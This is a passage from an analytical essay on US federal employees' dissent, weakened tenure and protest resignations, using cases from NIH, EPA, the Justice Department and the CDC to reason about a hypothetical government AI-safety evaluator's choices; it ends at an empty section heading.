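A year after the letter, 74 current and former staff wrote that Bhattacharya had "largely ignored" their concerns. Government Executive's *A year after sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that NIH had by then lost more than 4,400 people, about a fifth of its workforce. The agency had six political appointees, up from an average of less than one between 2009 and 2024. It had restored thousands of canceled grants, often under court order, but more than 1,000 remained canceled. It had also started accepting requests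 for money to close canceled studies in an orderly way, which addressed one of the signers' complaints. Their arguments may have contributed to that change, but nobody has shown that they did.

The signers' update describes NIH scientists who still do their old tasks but with less effect. Staff draft notices inviting research proposals, and NIH used to publish more than 700 a year. Halfway through the 2026 fiscal year, it had published 17. Adams and colleagues blame new layers of political review and limits set by NIH's own leaders. They also object to a plan to sort proposals into three broad bands and hide the exact review scores from the staff who recommend what to fund. They concede that tiny differences in score may mean little, but under the plan staff could not tell a proposal in the top 1 percent from one that barely made the top 25 percent.

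Like the hearings Ball received in the 1960s, Bhattacharya's roundtable gave the critics a respectful conversation and few visible results. Bhattacharya may still have been listening, since a director can consider an objection carefully and reject it. A health department spokesperson says he remains open to talking with the signers.

The EPA's leaders punished employees who signed a letter criticizing the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin. The "Declaration of Dissent", published on June 30, 2025, accused him of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters. About 270 current and former employees signed it, according to Senator Van Hollen's office (2026). On July 1 the head of the agency's ethics office wrote that the signers were simply exercising their right to free speech. On July 2 an EPA employment lawyer, Nate Nichols, advised against any action that might look like retaliation.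 On July 3 the agency put about 140 signers on leave.

Bogardus (2026) reports in *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite 'legal risk' warning* that investigators searched the computers of EPA employees who had signed a dissent letter and made them answer a survey about whether they had used government resources to view or sign it. The employees' union estimates that EPA removed nine people, fired six more who were still on probation, and suspended over 50 for two weeks without pay. Senate Democrats put the number fired at 20, and some estimates put suspensions above 100.

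A good record did not protect employees from removal. In one removal notice, EPA (2025) acknowledged the employee's "Distinguished" performance rating, awards and clean disciplinary history, but said the misconduct outweighed them. It faulted the employee for not providing enough data to support the letter's claims, and said the employee held a "trust-sensitive position" that required alignment with the agency's communications strategy.

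Zeldin says he won't tolerate staff who undermine an agenda that Americans voted for. In *Deep State Strikes, as EPA Employees Who Signed Anti-Trump Letter Sue*, Lucas (2026) likewise describes the fired staff as bureaucrats challenging elected leaders. This argument is strongest for employees who speak for the agency, because people may not trust a spokesperson who has publicly called its policies reckless. It is much weaker for a laboratory biologist who signed at home on his own phone, as one of those fired says he did. Signing did not stop anyone at EPA from carrying out Zeldin's decisions.

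Courts must make a similar comparison under the Supreme Court's *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), weighing a public employee's interest in speaking as a citizen against the government's interest in running its services well. Nichols thought the letter was probably protected. EPA replies that his email was preliminary advice about signers in general, not any individual's case.

Six of the fired employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board in December 2025, and their cases were still pending in May 2026. Seven probationary employees sued in two federal courts that summer, alleging that EPA targeted them because they had fewer job protections (Wagner 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*). In September, the union sued EPA for ending its contract, a decision it says was partly meant to make disciplining signers easier (Wagner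 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*). By the end of that month, no ruling on whether the firings were lawful had been reported.

Employees at other agencies ran very different risks for signing similar letters. PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) finds that signers at NASA and the National Science Foundation faced no discipline. The federal disaster agency put more than a dozen signers on paid leave for eight months and then reinstated them. PEER, an advocacy group, helps represent some of the fired EPA staff.

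The EPA letter attracted attention outside the agency, and 22 senators eventually asked Zeldin to reverse the punishments. But the letter had no visible effect on his policies. The signers had protested against the dismantling of EPA's research office, and less than three weeks later the agency announced that it would close the office.

### How to tell when influence has gone

Every expert loses arguments, and a government that hears a warning and rejects it may be doing its job. An expert therefore can't tell from one decision whether she is still heard. She can keep a record of what she recommended each time and whether anything changed, including small changes such as a clearer warning in a report or a test that her manager postponed instead of canceling. Suppose her advice used to change about one decision in four. She would then fail to change five decisions in a row about 24 percent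 of the time by bad luck alone, but ten in a row only about 6 percent of the time. After ten straight failures she should suspect that something has changed, though the cause could be harder questions or worse advice.

The timing of requests for her advice also matters. An evaluator who sees a policy while her superiors are still choosing between options can affect the choice. If she first sees it when they want help explaining it, she is in the same position as Thomson with his pamphlet. She should also notice if her superiors stop showing her the final version of documents she helped to write, or if meetings on her subject take place without anyone who understands the tests.

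Her results may also stop reaching anyone who could act on them. An office can keep running excellent tests after a halt to publication, such as the one at CAISI, but outsiders can no longer use the results to question a decision. If other agencies or Congress still receive the results, she may have influence there even after losing it with her manager. Some experts conclude that they have lost influence both with their managers and elsewhere, as several leaders of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did before they resigned in August 2025.

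Friendly treatment is poor evidence of whether an expert is being heard. Ball had regular access to the president, and at least one of the people the EPA fired had its top performance rating. An evaluator will learn more by asking her manager, before the next test begins, what result would delay a model's release or change the office's advice. If he names one, she can later check whether he kept to it. If he says no result would, the test may still be useful to somebody, but it isn't informing the release decision or the office's advice.

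## How secure are the officials who stay?

An evaluator who keeps asking her manager awkward questions needs some job security. Most career officials in the US government had it until 2025, and the people who urged them in 2016 to stay and object could largely take it for granted.

### Tenure before 2025

Candela (2026), in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*, traces federal employees' job protection to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which barred firing them for political reasons. In 1912 Congress allowed agencies to remove career staff only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of" the service. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 created the modern system, including the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Justice Department fired Candela, one of its lawyers, in August 2025, and she is appealing to that board.

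Under the 1978 system, agencies hire career staff on their qualifications and put them on probation, usually for a year. After that, an agency that wants to remove someone for misconduct must normally give 30 days' written notice with its reasons, allow at least a week for a reply, and issue a written decision. The employee can then appeal to the board, where the agency has to prove its case before an administrative judge. An employee who loses there can appeal to a federal court. For poor performance, the agency can use a separate procedure with a lower standard of proof, but it must first give the employee a chance to improve.

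Suppose a manager fired a tenured evaluator for insubordination after she wrote a memo objecting to the cancellation of a test. The agency would have to show that she had disobeyed an instruction, and writing a memo is not disobedience. But her manager could still move her to other work, and the agency could abolish her post or relocate it, as the Agriculture Department did with its economists.

### Who leaves when the president changes

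Many officials with secure jobs left anyway. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied the personnel records of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career staff left at higher rates after presidential elections, especially at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. Kathleen Doherty, Lewis and Scott Limbocker looked more closely at senior career officials and also found that more of them left when the president changed. Personnel records seldom include the reason someone left. Some of these officials probably left because they objected to the new policies, and others because they had lost influence or reached retirement age.

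The economists Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees came and went with their party, but the civil service as a whole showed no such cycle, so at any time many officials were working for a president from the other party. This is compatible with the finding about senior staff, because they are a small part of the workforce.

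Spenkuch and his colleagues also tested whether political disagreement affected officials' work by comparing contracts managed by the same procurement officer before and after the presidency changed parties. When the other party held the presidency, the officer's contracts had more delays, and their cost overruns were about 8 percent larger. The economists attribute this to lower morale. The result gives some support to presidents who worry about unsympathetic staff, but it falls far short of showing sabotage, and it concerns procurement officers, not people who test AI models.

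### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

The law has long exempted posts of a "policy-determining" character from the usual rules on notice and appeal. Presidents had used the exemption for political appointees until Trump's Schedule F order of 2020 extended it to career staff. Joe Biden revoked that order, and in 2024 his administration tried to make a revival harder with a regulation that let employees appeal if an agency moved them into such a category against their will. The final rule for Schedule Policy/Career, the revived version of Schedule F, repealed that regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service.

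No position moved into Schedule Policy/Career until June 3, 2026, when Trump signed an order with a 229-page list of positions to move. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, Bednar (2026) counts over 4,800 positions on the list, held by about 8,000 people, far fewer than the 50,000 that officials had estimated. About 97 percent of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. Coverage varies widely between agencies. The White House budget office, with 518 employees, had 137 positions on the list, while the Agriculture Department, with more than 74,000 employees, had 81.

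The Commerce Department, which includes NIST and the AI testing center, was among the five departments with the most positions on the list. Most of the listed titles are managerial, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included some epidemiologists and health scientists too. Two people with the same title may therefore have different protections.

Bednar, a law professor who opposes the policy, suspects that the administration started with senior managers because converting their posts is easiest to defend in court, and that it will convert others if it wins. By August the State Department was already looking for more posts to convert (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*), which is some evidence for this view.

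Several unions and advocacy groups have sued. The parties dispute how much influence on policy a job must have to count as "policy-determining" under the law. OPM's guidance has included people who merely work with unpublished policy proposals, which could cover a large share of federal employees in Washington. They also dispute whether the government can take away, without a hearing, tenure that employees have already earned. A precedent from the 1980s helps the plaintiffs, because an appeals court rejected an earlier reclassification that the government had not justified. But the president made the June transfers himself, and the law that requires agencies to justify their decisions may not apply to him.

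### Paid to leave

The government also encouraged employees to resign. On January 28, 2025, OPM emailed most civilian employees an offer of "deferred resignation". Those who accepted within about two weeks could stop working and keep their pay and benefits until the end of September. In the same email, OPM warned that the government could not guarantee the jobs of those who stayed. About 75,000 people accepted, roughly 3 percent of the workforce, and later rounds at individual agencies brought the total to about 154,000 by summer.

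Unions argued that the offer promised money Congress had not approved and forced people to decide without reliable information. A court dismissed their case in September 2025 on procedural grounds, and their appeal was awaiting a decision after argument in July 2026, according to AFGE, the largest federal employees' union.

An evaluator earning $120,000 would have received about $80,000 for eight months without work. Of the two evaluators described earlier who could move to a private company, one prefers the government job by $60,000 a year and the other by $20,000. The payment covers the less devoted evaluator's loss for four years, but the more devoted one's for only 16 months. On money alone, the less devoted evaluator should have been the first to accept. But the offer came with a threat to the job itself, and an evaluator who expected the government to end the safety tests had little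 reason to turn down $80,000 and stay.

### Probationary staff

In mid-February 2025, agencies began firing employees who were still on probation. They dismissed about 25,000, many with a form letter citing poor performance, although managers had often not assessed their work. Because probation depends on time in the post, the dismissals most affected new offices such as the AI Safety Institute, where nearly everyone was a recent hire.

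The employees won in court but got little back. In March, Judge William Alsup ordered several agencies to offer thousands of them their jobs back, as Michigan Public's *Thousands of fired federal workers must be offered reinstatement, a judge rules* (2025) reports, but the Supreme Court soon paused that order. In September, Alsup ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully in directing the firings. He told agencies to correct the employees' records but did not order them to rehire anyone, and he acknowledged that many had found other work, according to People's World's *Government workers, AFSCME cheer judge's ruling against Trump's firings*. The government appealed, and in August 2026 its lawyers told the appeals court that OPM had stayed within its authority and that the workers were "simply out of luck", Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* reports.

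A ruling that a dismissal was illegal may do little to get an expert her job back. It helps her reputation, because future employers will not find a false claim of poor performance in her file, but her office is still without her expertise.

### Firing under the Constitution

The administration has also argued that the Constitution overrides the tenure Congress has given some career officials. Article II gives the president the executive power. Courts distinguish between "officers", who exercise significant government authority, and ordinary employees. Most officers below the heads of agencies are "inferior officers", who work under a superior. The administration says it can dismiss inferior officers at will, even those in career posts.

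On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent and probably leaves the leaders of dozens of similar agencies without protection. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court upheld protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve. Neither case concerned career staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Congress can protect inferior officers from dismissal, and that its reasoning could also affect civil service tenure.

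In the leading case on that question, the Justice Department dismissed two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, in February 2025 without giving a reason, although immigration judges are career employees of the department. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board upheld the dismissals, reversing one of its own administrative judges, according to Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026). The board held that it could not review the attorney general's use of Article II to remove certain inferior officers.

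Other judges have been less receptive. On October 26, 2026, a federal court in New York ruled that the department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a prosecutor and the daughter of the former FBI director. Her dismissal letter had cited Article II, NOTUS reports. The court found that the firing violated the separation of powers and her right to due process (Ricketts, 2026, *Quick Take*). In early December, another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

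As of December 5, 2026, the question is unsettled. The full appeals court will hear Jackler and Jaroch's case on December 10, almost 22 months after they lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court may well make the final decision.

An evaluator who runs tests and reports the results is probably an employee, not an officer, because she makes no decision that binds anyone. The director of a testing center would be less secure, especially if Congress gave the center power to block a model's release. Giving safety officials more authority could therefore make them easier to fire.

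### Where an official can still object

Federal law gives officials several ways to dissent besides going to their manager. Most of these are still available, but the president now has more control over the people who run them.

Inspectors general report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but declined to reinstate them because he could give the notice and dismiss them again. An evaluator can still file a complaint, and an inspector general can still investigate it, but an inspector general who embarrasses the president now has reason to fear dismissal.

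The Office of Special Counsel, which is unrelated to special counsels such as Robert Mueller, investigates retaliation against whistleblowers and other banned personnel practices. It can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to suspend a dismissal while the office investigates. Hampton Dellinger, then its head, did this for thousands of fired probationary employees at the Agriculture Department, and in March 2025 the board temporarily reinstated them. The same day, an appeals court allowed Trump to remove Dellinger. Under new leadership, the office dropped its effort to help probationary employees elsewhere in the government.

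Officials in Schedule Policy/Career posts can no longer take complaints about retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel. The ban on punishing whistleblowers still applies to them, but their own agencies enforce it. OPM (2026) has given agencies a model policy to adopt, and Defense One (2026) reports that the agency's general counsel reviews the complaints. A general counsel may be fair, but usually owes the job to the leadership the official is complaining about.

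The appeals board is also weaker. The Supreme Court allowed Trump to dismiss one of the board's members, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts, and for several months in 2025 the board had too few members to decide cases. Thousands of cases are now waiting. A newer rule lets OPM declare current employees unsuitable for federal work, order their removal and hear the appeals itself. AFGE and three other unions sued over that rule in August 2026.

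Congress may be the best remaining audience for officials' concerns. Since 1912 federal law has protected employees' right to give information to its members and committees, including employees in policy posts. Congress can still hold hearings, demand documents and change an agency's budget if the president replaces a watchdog. But the 1912 law provides no simple way to get a job back after retaliation, and a committee whose chair supports the administration may not investigate. An evaluator whose results include classified information or trade secrets should also take legal advice before sharing them.

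Courts have continued to block some measures. In September 2026, for example, a judge found that the government's hiring essay about advancing Trump's executive orders probably violated the First Amendment and suspended it for most federal jobs. OPM replaced the question.

### The case for easier dismissal

The administration says the old protections made officials unaccountable to elected leaders. In its June order, the White House cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could remove a seriously poor performer. These surveys measure beliefs, but supervisors who expect to fail will not try to remove anyone. The Government Accountability Office, an independent source, found in 2015 that removing a permanent employee for poor performance typically took six months to a year, and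 sometimes longer.

Supporters can add that most private employees in America also lack tenure, and that the new category is far more limited than the patronage system Congress ended in 1883. Agencies must still hire for these posts on merit and without regard to party. The June order requires them to set aside bonuses for good work. The first transfer covered less than 0.5 percent of the workforce, which Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026) calls "more restrained than expected."

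This argument is most convincing for senior managers. A president who decides to end a testing program is entitled to a division head who will end it, and should not need a year of hearings to get one. The argument is weaker for an epidemiologist whose main job is to count infections correctly. It also does little to justify dismissing someone without a reason, as happened to Jackler and Jaroch. If an agency thinks an employee works badly, it can say so and let an outsider check. Without that check, nobody can easily tell whether the agency removed a poor performer or an inconvenient one. The government could have addressed the delays by speeding up appeals instead of abolishing them for some posts.

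### What insecurity does to the choice

Most evaluators who have finished probation still have their old rights on paper, and most who object will not be fired for it. But the risk is higher than it was, so speaking up puts more of their future work in jeopardy. Suppose an objection would prevent 2 units of harm on average, and the rest of the evaluator's time in the job would prevent 15. If objecting adds 2 percentage points to her chance of dismissal, she loses the chance to prevent 0.3 units on average, so she should object. If it adds 20 points, the average loss is 3 units, and she does more good by keeping quiet.

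The government also loses when the evaluator stays silent, because an appointee who wants to know about a dangerous model doesn't get the warning. Easier dismissal, which was meant to make officials more responsive to elected leaders, may also make them less useful.

An insecure job is not always a reason to keep quiet, however. Agencies chose the people they fired in February 2025 by how long they had held their posts, so keeping quiet would have saved none of them. Suppose the evaluator has an even chance of losing her job soon even if she says nothing, and that if she would otherwise keep it, objecting has a one in five chance of getting her fired. Objecting then raises her risk by only 10 points, from 50 to 60 percent. That is an expected loss of 1.5 units, less than the 2 that objecting would prevent, so she should speak while she can. Her decision should therefore depend on how much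 objecting would add to her risk, which may be very different from her total risk.

Weaker tenure also reduces the value of waiting for the government to change its mind. In the earlier comparison, the possibility of such a change added 3 units to the value of staying, raising it to 6, against 5 for the outside job. But the full 3 units count only if the official is sure to still be in her post when the change comes. If she has only a 60 percent chance of lasting that long, waiting adds 1.8 units and staying is worth 4.8. That is slightly less than the outside job, even before counting the work she would lose if the agency fired her earlier.

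These risks depend on details an evaluator can check. Her personnel records show when her probation ends and what kind of appointment she holds, and her agency had to notify everyone whose post moved into Schedule Policy/Career in June. If her probation ends in three weeks and the decision she opposes is two months away, she can wait to object without falling into the effectiveness trap, because she knows when she will speak up.

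An official who plans to resign publicly if her office starts reporting failed tests as passes may lose her job in a round of cuts before that happens. She could still speak out, but she would no longer have a post to give up, and people might take her for a disgruntled former employee. She should therefore be more careful about saving a resignation for later.

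## Does a public resignation change anything?

An official who keeps a resignation in reserve needs some idea of what it would achieve. The government can usually accept it, fill the post and carry on. Any wider effect of a public resignation depends on what other people learn from it and then do.

### Why people believe someone who quits

Resigning in protest is more credible than complaining, because few people would give up a salary over a complaint they don't believe. Economists call such an act a costly signal. Suppose newspaper readers think there is a 30 percent chance that an AI testing office is hiding dangerous results. They think an evaluator there would have a 40 percent chance of resigning in protest if this were true, and a 5 percent chance if it weren't. If she resigns in protest, they should raise their estimate to about 77 percent. But if she had a better-paid job waiting,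 she might have resigned in protest even if the office was hiding nothing. If readers put that chance at 20 percent instead of 5, they should raise their estimate only to about 46 percent. The signal is also weak if she was about to retire or lose her job.

Outsiders may also learn facts from a public resignation. Clark describes a spokesman for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) who resigned in 2018 after the attorney general and the agency's acting head made misleading statements about raids. He had told agency officials that the information was wrong, and they had asked him to deflect questions. The public could not have known this if he had left quietly. But outsiders learn nothing new if the facts are already public or the official cannot reveal them. For example, an evaluator alarmed by classified evidence could say that she was alarmed but could not disclose the evidence.

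A public resignation may also show colleagues who object privately that they are not alone. Suppose ten evaluators all dislike signing misleading reports, but each would refuse only if she expected at least three others to refuse. If they keep their views to themselves, all ten may sign. A respected colleague's resignation may get them talking and show them how many of them object. This helps only if enough of them stay and refuse to sign. If they all resign too, the manager can hire people who will sign.

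### A rare and expensive act

The best-known figures on American resignations come from *Resignation in Protest*, a 1975 book by the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck. They studied senior officials who had resigned since 1900. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official openly criticized the government in the six months before leaving or the two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, gives their results.

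| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resigners who protested | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Of the American officials who resigned in public protest, 11.8 percent returned to government in any post, compared with 35.8 percent of those who left quietly. Weisband and Franck blamed an American habit of prizing "team play". They thought British ministers did better after resigning because they kept their seats in Parliament, and proposed a constitutional amendment to fill the US cabinet from Congress.

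Shapiro doubts that the figures show how much protesting hurt an official's chances of returning to government. A protester might have stayed out because the other party took power, or because he no longer wanted a job there. Protesters were also not always selfless. Weisband and Franck admired Harold Ickes for leaving Harry Truman's cabinet on principle, but Truman thought Ickes badly wanted to be president. Shapiro also defends Dean Acheson, the future secretary of state, who quietly left Franklin Roosevelt's Treasury in 1933 over economic policy. Acheson thought that the elected president was entitled to decide, and that a public fight might cripple a policy voters could judge for themselves.

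Even so, protesting is likely to do some harm to an official's career. That discourages officials from protesting, but it gives outsiders more reason to believe those who do.

Clark counted more than a hundred principled resignations between 2017 and 2021. Fifty-five of the officials worked full-time for the government, including 21 civil servants and 27 Trump appointees. Another 87 worked part-time, mostly on advisory boards, and Barack Obama or his appointees had chosen 59 of them. Part-time advisers lose little by leaving, so most of the 87 sent a weaker signal. Clark's definition is broad, covering anyone who indicated that they were leaving over something Trump had done or said. She knows of no similar list for earlier presidents.

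Many of these people resigned for reasons other than changing a policy. Clark finds that some wanted to avoid taking part in it, some to distance themselves from it, and some to admit that staying was futile. The senior American diplomat in Beijing quit in 2017 to avoid notifying China that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement. His resignation did not stop the withdrawal, but he avoided taking part in it. MaryAnn Tierney, second-in-command at the federal disaster agency, gave a reason close to Arendt's when she resigned in 2025. She told her staff that "my presence enables this", according to the Revolving Door Project's *The Would-Be Pawns Sacrificing Their Own Civil Service Jobs* (2026).

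Protest resignations seem to have become more common in Trump's second term. CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* lists 72 officials who left publicly in the term's early months over requests they thought illegal or contrary to their oaths. CREW is a watchdog group critical of the administration, and 21 of the resignations came from one office. But CREW's definition is narrower than Clark's, and she found only 55 full-time officials in four years.

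### The Saturday Night Massacre

Attorney General Elliot Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, left office on October 20, 1973, rather than fire Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor, who was demanding Richard Nixon's White House tapes. Their departures did not prevent the firing, which Robert Bork, the next in line, carried out that evening. But a public outcry followed, and Nixon soon agreed to give up the tapes. The House began an impeachment inquiry, and Nixon resigned the following August.

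Nobody can say how much of the outcry was about the resignations and how much was about Cox's dismissal. Richardson's stand was narrower than people often remember. Shapiro notes that Richardson had promised the Senate not to fire Cox without cause. In the week before the firing, Richardson had helped the White House seek compromises that would have limited Cox's access to evidence.

Bork, who fired Cox after Richardson and Ruckelshaus refused to, had also considered resigning. He told Congress that he stayed because he doubted any of the department's other senior officials would remain if he left. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both urged him to stay if he fired Cox. Bork kept Cox's staff at work and appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. The investigation survived partly because the two resignations alarmed the public and partly because Bork kept the department running. The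 opposition party's control of Congress also mattered, because Congress could act on the public's alarm.

Neither resigner paid the usual price. Richardson joined Gerald Ford's cabinet, and Ruckelshaus returned to run the Environmental Protection Agency under Reagan.

### The Eric Adams case

In September 2024 federal prosecutors charged New York's mayor, Eric Adams, with bribery, fraud and seeking illegal foreign donations. The following February the acting deputy attorney general, Emil Bove, ordered them to drop the case. He said he had not assessed the evidence, and that the prosecution was limiting Adams's ability to help with immigration enforcement. He also wanted the government to be able to bring the charges again.

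The judge, Dale Ho, describes what followed in his opinion in *United States of America v. Eric Adams* (Ho 2025). Danielle Sassoon, who led the prosecutors' office, wrote to the attorney general that Adams's lawyers had urged "what amounted to a quid pro quo". Adams and his lawyers denied any such deal. Sassoon offered to resign if the department would not reconsider. Bove accepted and accused her of claiming a right to interpret the Constitution against the policies of "a democratically elected President". Five department lawyers in Washington also resigned, as did Hagan Scotten, a prosecutor on the case. Sassoon and Scotten had clerked for conservative Supreme Court justices, so it was hard to dismiss them as Trump's political opponents.

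Bove gave the remaining lawyers in the department's corruption section an hour to decide who would sign the motion, and one agreed to do so. *A Lone Bove in Federal Court* (Bower, 2025) reports that he presented the government's case alone at the hearing.

On April 2 Ho dismissed the charges permanently. He wrote that "everything here smacks of a bargain" and that the government could no longer use the charges as leverage over Adams. But he held that no court can force the Justice Department to prosecute. The prosecutors who resigned had wanted to continue the case, and Adams never stood trial.

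It is unclear how much the resignations influenced the ruling. Ho quoted the letters at length. They revealed that Bove had collected a prosecutor's notes after a meeting with Adams's lawyers, and that prosecutors were ready to add an obstruction charge. But Bove's own memo openly gave immigration as a reason, and the department did not oppose Adams's separate request for a permanent dismissal. Ho might well have ruled the same way without the letters, but the public would have known much less about what he was ruling on.

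### Technologists and health officials

On February 25, 2025, 21 engineers, data scientists and product managers quit the former US Digital Service, which Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had absorbed. In a joint letter, they said that they would not use their skills to "dismantle critical public services" and that interviewers, some of whom would not give their names, had asked staff about political loyalty. DOGE's cuts continued, and *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse* (Slodysko and Tau, 2025) reports that the White House dismissed the idea that protests could deter Trump.

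The office lost about a third of its remaining 65 or so staff, which may have mattered more to Musk than the letter did. Only one of the roughly 40 people DOGE had laid off from the office earlier that month was an engineer, so DOGE apparently wanted to keep technical staff. But the technologists who resigned had held senior jobs at companies such as Google and Amazon and could probably find new ones, which made their resignations a smaller sacrifice and a weaker signal.

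Four leaders of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) resigned that August, after the administration ousted the agency's director, Susan Monarez. She had clashed with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., over vaccines. One of the four, Demetre Daskalakis, who led the CDC's work on immunization, said the "firewall between science and ideology" had broken down. Staff gathered outside the Atlanta headquarters to applaud the departing leaders, which at least showed everyone there how many colleagues sympathized.

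Another of the four, Debra Houry, testified to the Senate with Monarez in September. Kennedy kept his job, and in December the CDC stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. The public heard a detailed warning from people who knew the agency well, but the agency lost the heads of its immunization, infectious disease and data work just as the vaccine decisions were being made.

### Minnesota's fraud cases

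The prosecutors who left the US attorney's office in Minnesota in January 2026 also failed to change the policy they reportedly objected to. KAXE (2026) reports that the turmoil had little apparent effect that day on the more than 2,000 federal immigration personnel in the state. According to MPR News (2026), the Justice Department maintained that there was "no basis" for a criminal civil rights investigation into the shooting of Renee Good.

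The effect on the office was much clearer. CBS News' *With latest Minnesota fraud case looming, the lead prosecutors have quit* reports that departures left it with as few as 17 prosecutors, down from 70 under Joe Biden. All four lawyers who had led a $250 million case over meals a nonprofit never served to children had left. Two prosecutors who had joined the office in 2024 took over the final trial. The Justice Department sent military lawyers and tried to borrow prosecutors from Detroit and Los Angeles (Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Turns to Military Lawyers as Minnesota Prosecutors Quit* (2026)).

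Unrelated cases suffered too. The Minnesota Star Tribune found that the office had dropped six criminal cases in about ten days, nearly all involving drugs. In one, nobody appeared for the prosecution at a hearing, and a week later the office asked to dismiss the charges instead of assigning a new lawyer. The judge ordered the defendant's immediate release, though the office could refile all six cases.

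The January resignations caused only part of this. The office had already shrunk to fewer than 40 prosecutors by October 2025, and people close to those who left also mentioned caseloads and organizational problems. Fraud work continued. In October 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ’s Fraud Division and the U.S. Attorney’s Office for the District Minnesota* (2026) announced new cases involving nearly $30 million in benefits, though no one can know what the experienced team would have found by then. In December, 16 cases of alleged assault on immigration officers were heading for dismissal, according to O'Neal's *All 16 ICE assault cases touted by former AG Pam Bondi* (2026), but nothing shows that the loss of staff was to blame.

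### Policy, public knowledge and the agency

| Resignations | Policy | Public knowledge | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watergate, 1973 | Cox fired, but a new prosecutor continued | Public outcry | Bork kept it running |
| Adams case, 2025 | Case dropped, but leverage lost | Detailed letters | Lost senior corruption prosecutors |
| Digital service, 2025 | No visible change | Joint letter | Lost a third of remaining staff |
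| CDC, 2025 | No visible change | Interviews and testimony | Lost four leaders |
| Minnesota, 2026 | No visible change | Motives reported by the press | Lost its lead fraud prosecutors |

The two cases that had some effect on policy had an audience with the power to act, Congress in 1973 and a judge in 2025. The CDC leaders also had an audience in Congress, but the president's party controlled it. Five prominent cases are too few to establish a rule, and quieter resignations may have persuaded someone without drawing attention.

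Researchers seem not to have tested directly whether the public cares, only related questions. In *Vacancies and Acting Officials*, Miller and Piper (2024) report three survey experiments about Biden's use of temporary officials. They found little evidence that voters punish presidents for filling posts this way, though they had expected it. A post left vacant by a protest resignation might attract more attention, but an official shouldn't assume that voters will notice who replaces her.

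### Alone or together, early or late

A group resignation is harder to dismiss as one person's grievance, but it also takes more expertise out of government. After Trump blamed "both sides" for violence at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in 2017, members of one of his business councils agreed to disband it. They could leave together without leaving any public work undone. When only some members of an advisory body resign, they may achieve less. Six members of the presidential council on HIV/AIDS resigned in June 2017, and Trump fired the rest six months later.

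A group can also protest without leaving the government. In February 2020, the Justice Department overruled four prosecutors' sentencing recommendation for Trump's ally Roger Stone. All four withdrew from the case, but only one left the department. The judge still sentenced Stone to much less than they had originally recommended, but the department kept three of them for other cases. The threat to resign together in January 2021 was more effective, because it stopped the plan without anyone having to resign.

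Timing affects both what officials give up by resigning and what their resignation can change. Sassoon objected before anyone had filed the motion, which a judge would then have to rule on. Melanie Krause, the acting head of the tax agency, resigned in April 2025 over a deal to share immigrants' tax data, but the government had already signed it. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, 23 Trump appointees resigned with less than two weeks of the presidency left. Critics called this too late, though one Republican consultant told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that resigning was by then the only way to break with Trump. The appointees gave up two weeks' pay at most, so their resignations showed much less conviction than they would have a year earlier.

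### Giving reasons

Sahan Journal reports that none of the Minnesota prosecutors' farewell emails gave a reason for leaving. The public learned about the dispute through the press, but had to rely on anonymous accounts from people familiar with it. The Treasury's top lawyer, Brian Morrissey, resigned in May 2026, hours after the administration announced a $1.8 billion fund that could pay Trump's political allies. His letter reportedly thanked Trump. The timing suggests he objected to the fund, but outsiders cannot tell whether he thought it was illegal, unwise or merely embarrassing.

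An official's explanation for resigning can also come too late to be useful. Richard Barker resigned as acting US attorney in eastern Washington in July 2025, while his staff were preparing a conspiracy charge against nine people over a protest. He explained in an interview the following March that he could not support the charge. If he had said so when he left, the defendants' lawyers and the public could have used his view while the case was new.

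The Contrarian, an opinion site opposed to Trump, urges officials who quit to speak up, because they can inform voters and lawmakers and leave a record for the courts. But they should be careful about what they claim. Shapiro warns that someone who has just given up a career wants to feel justified and may leave out inconvenient facts. An evaluator would be more persuasive if she named the test her office canceled, said what it was for, and gave the government's reasons fairly.

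### Resigning or waiting to be fired

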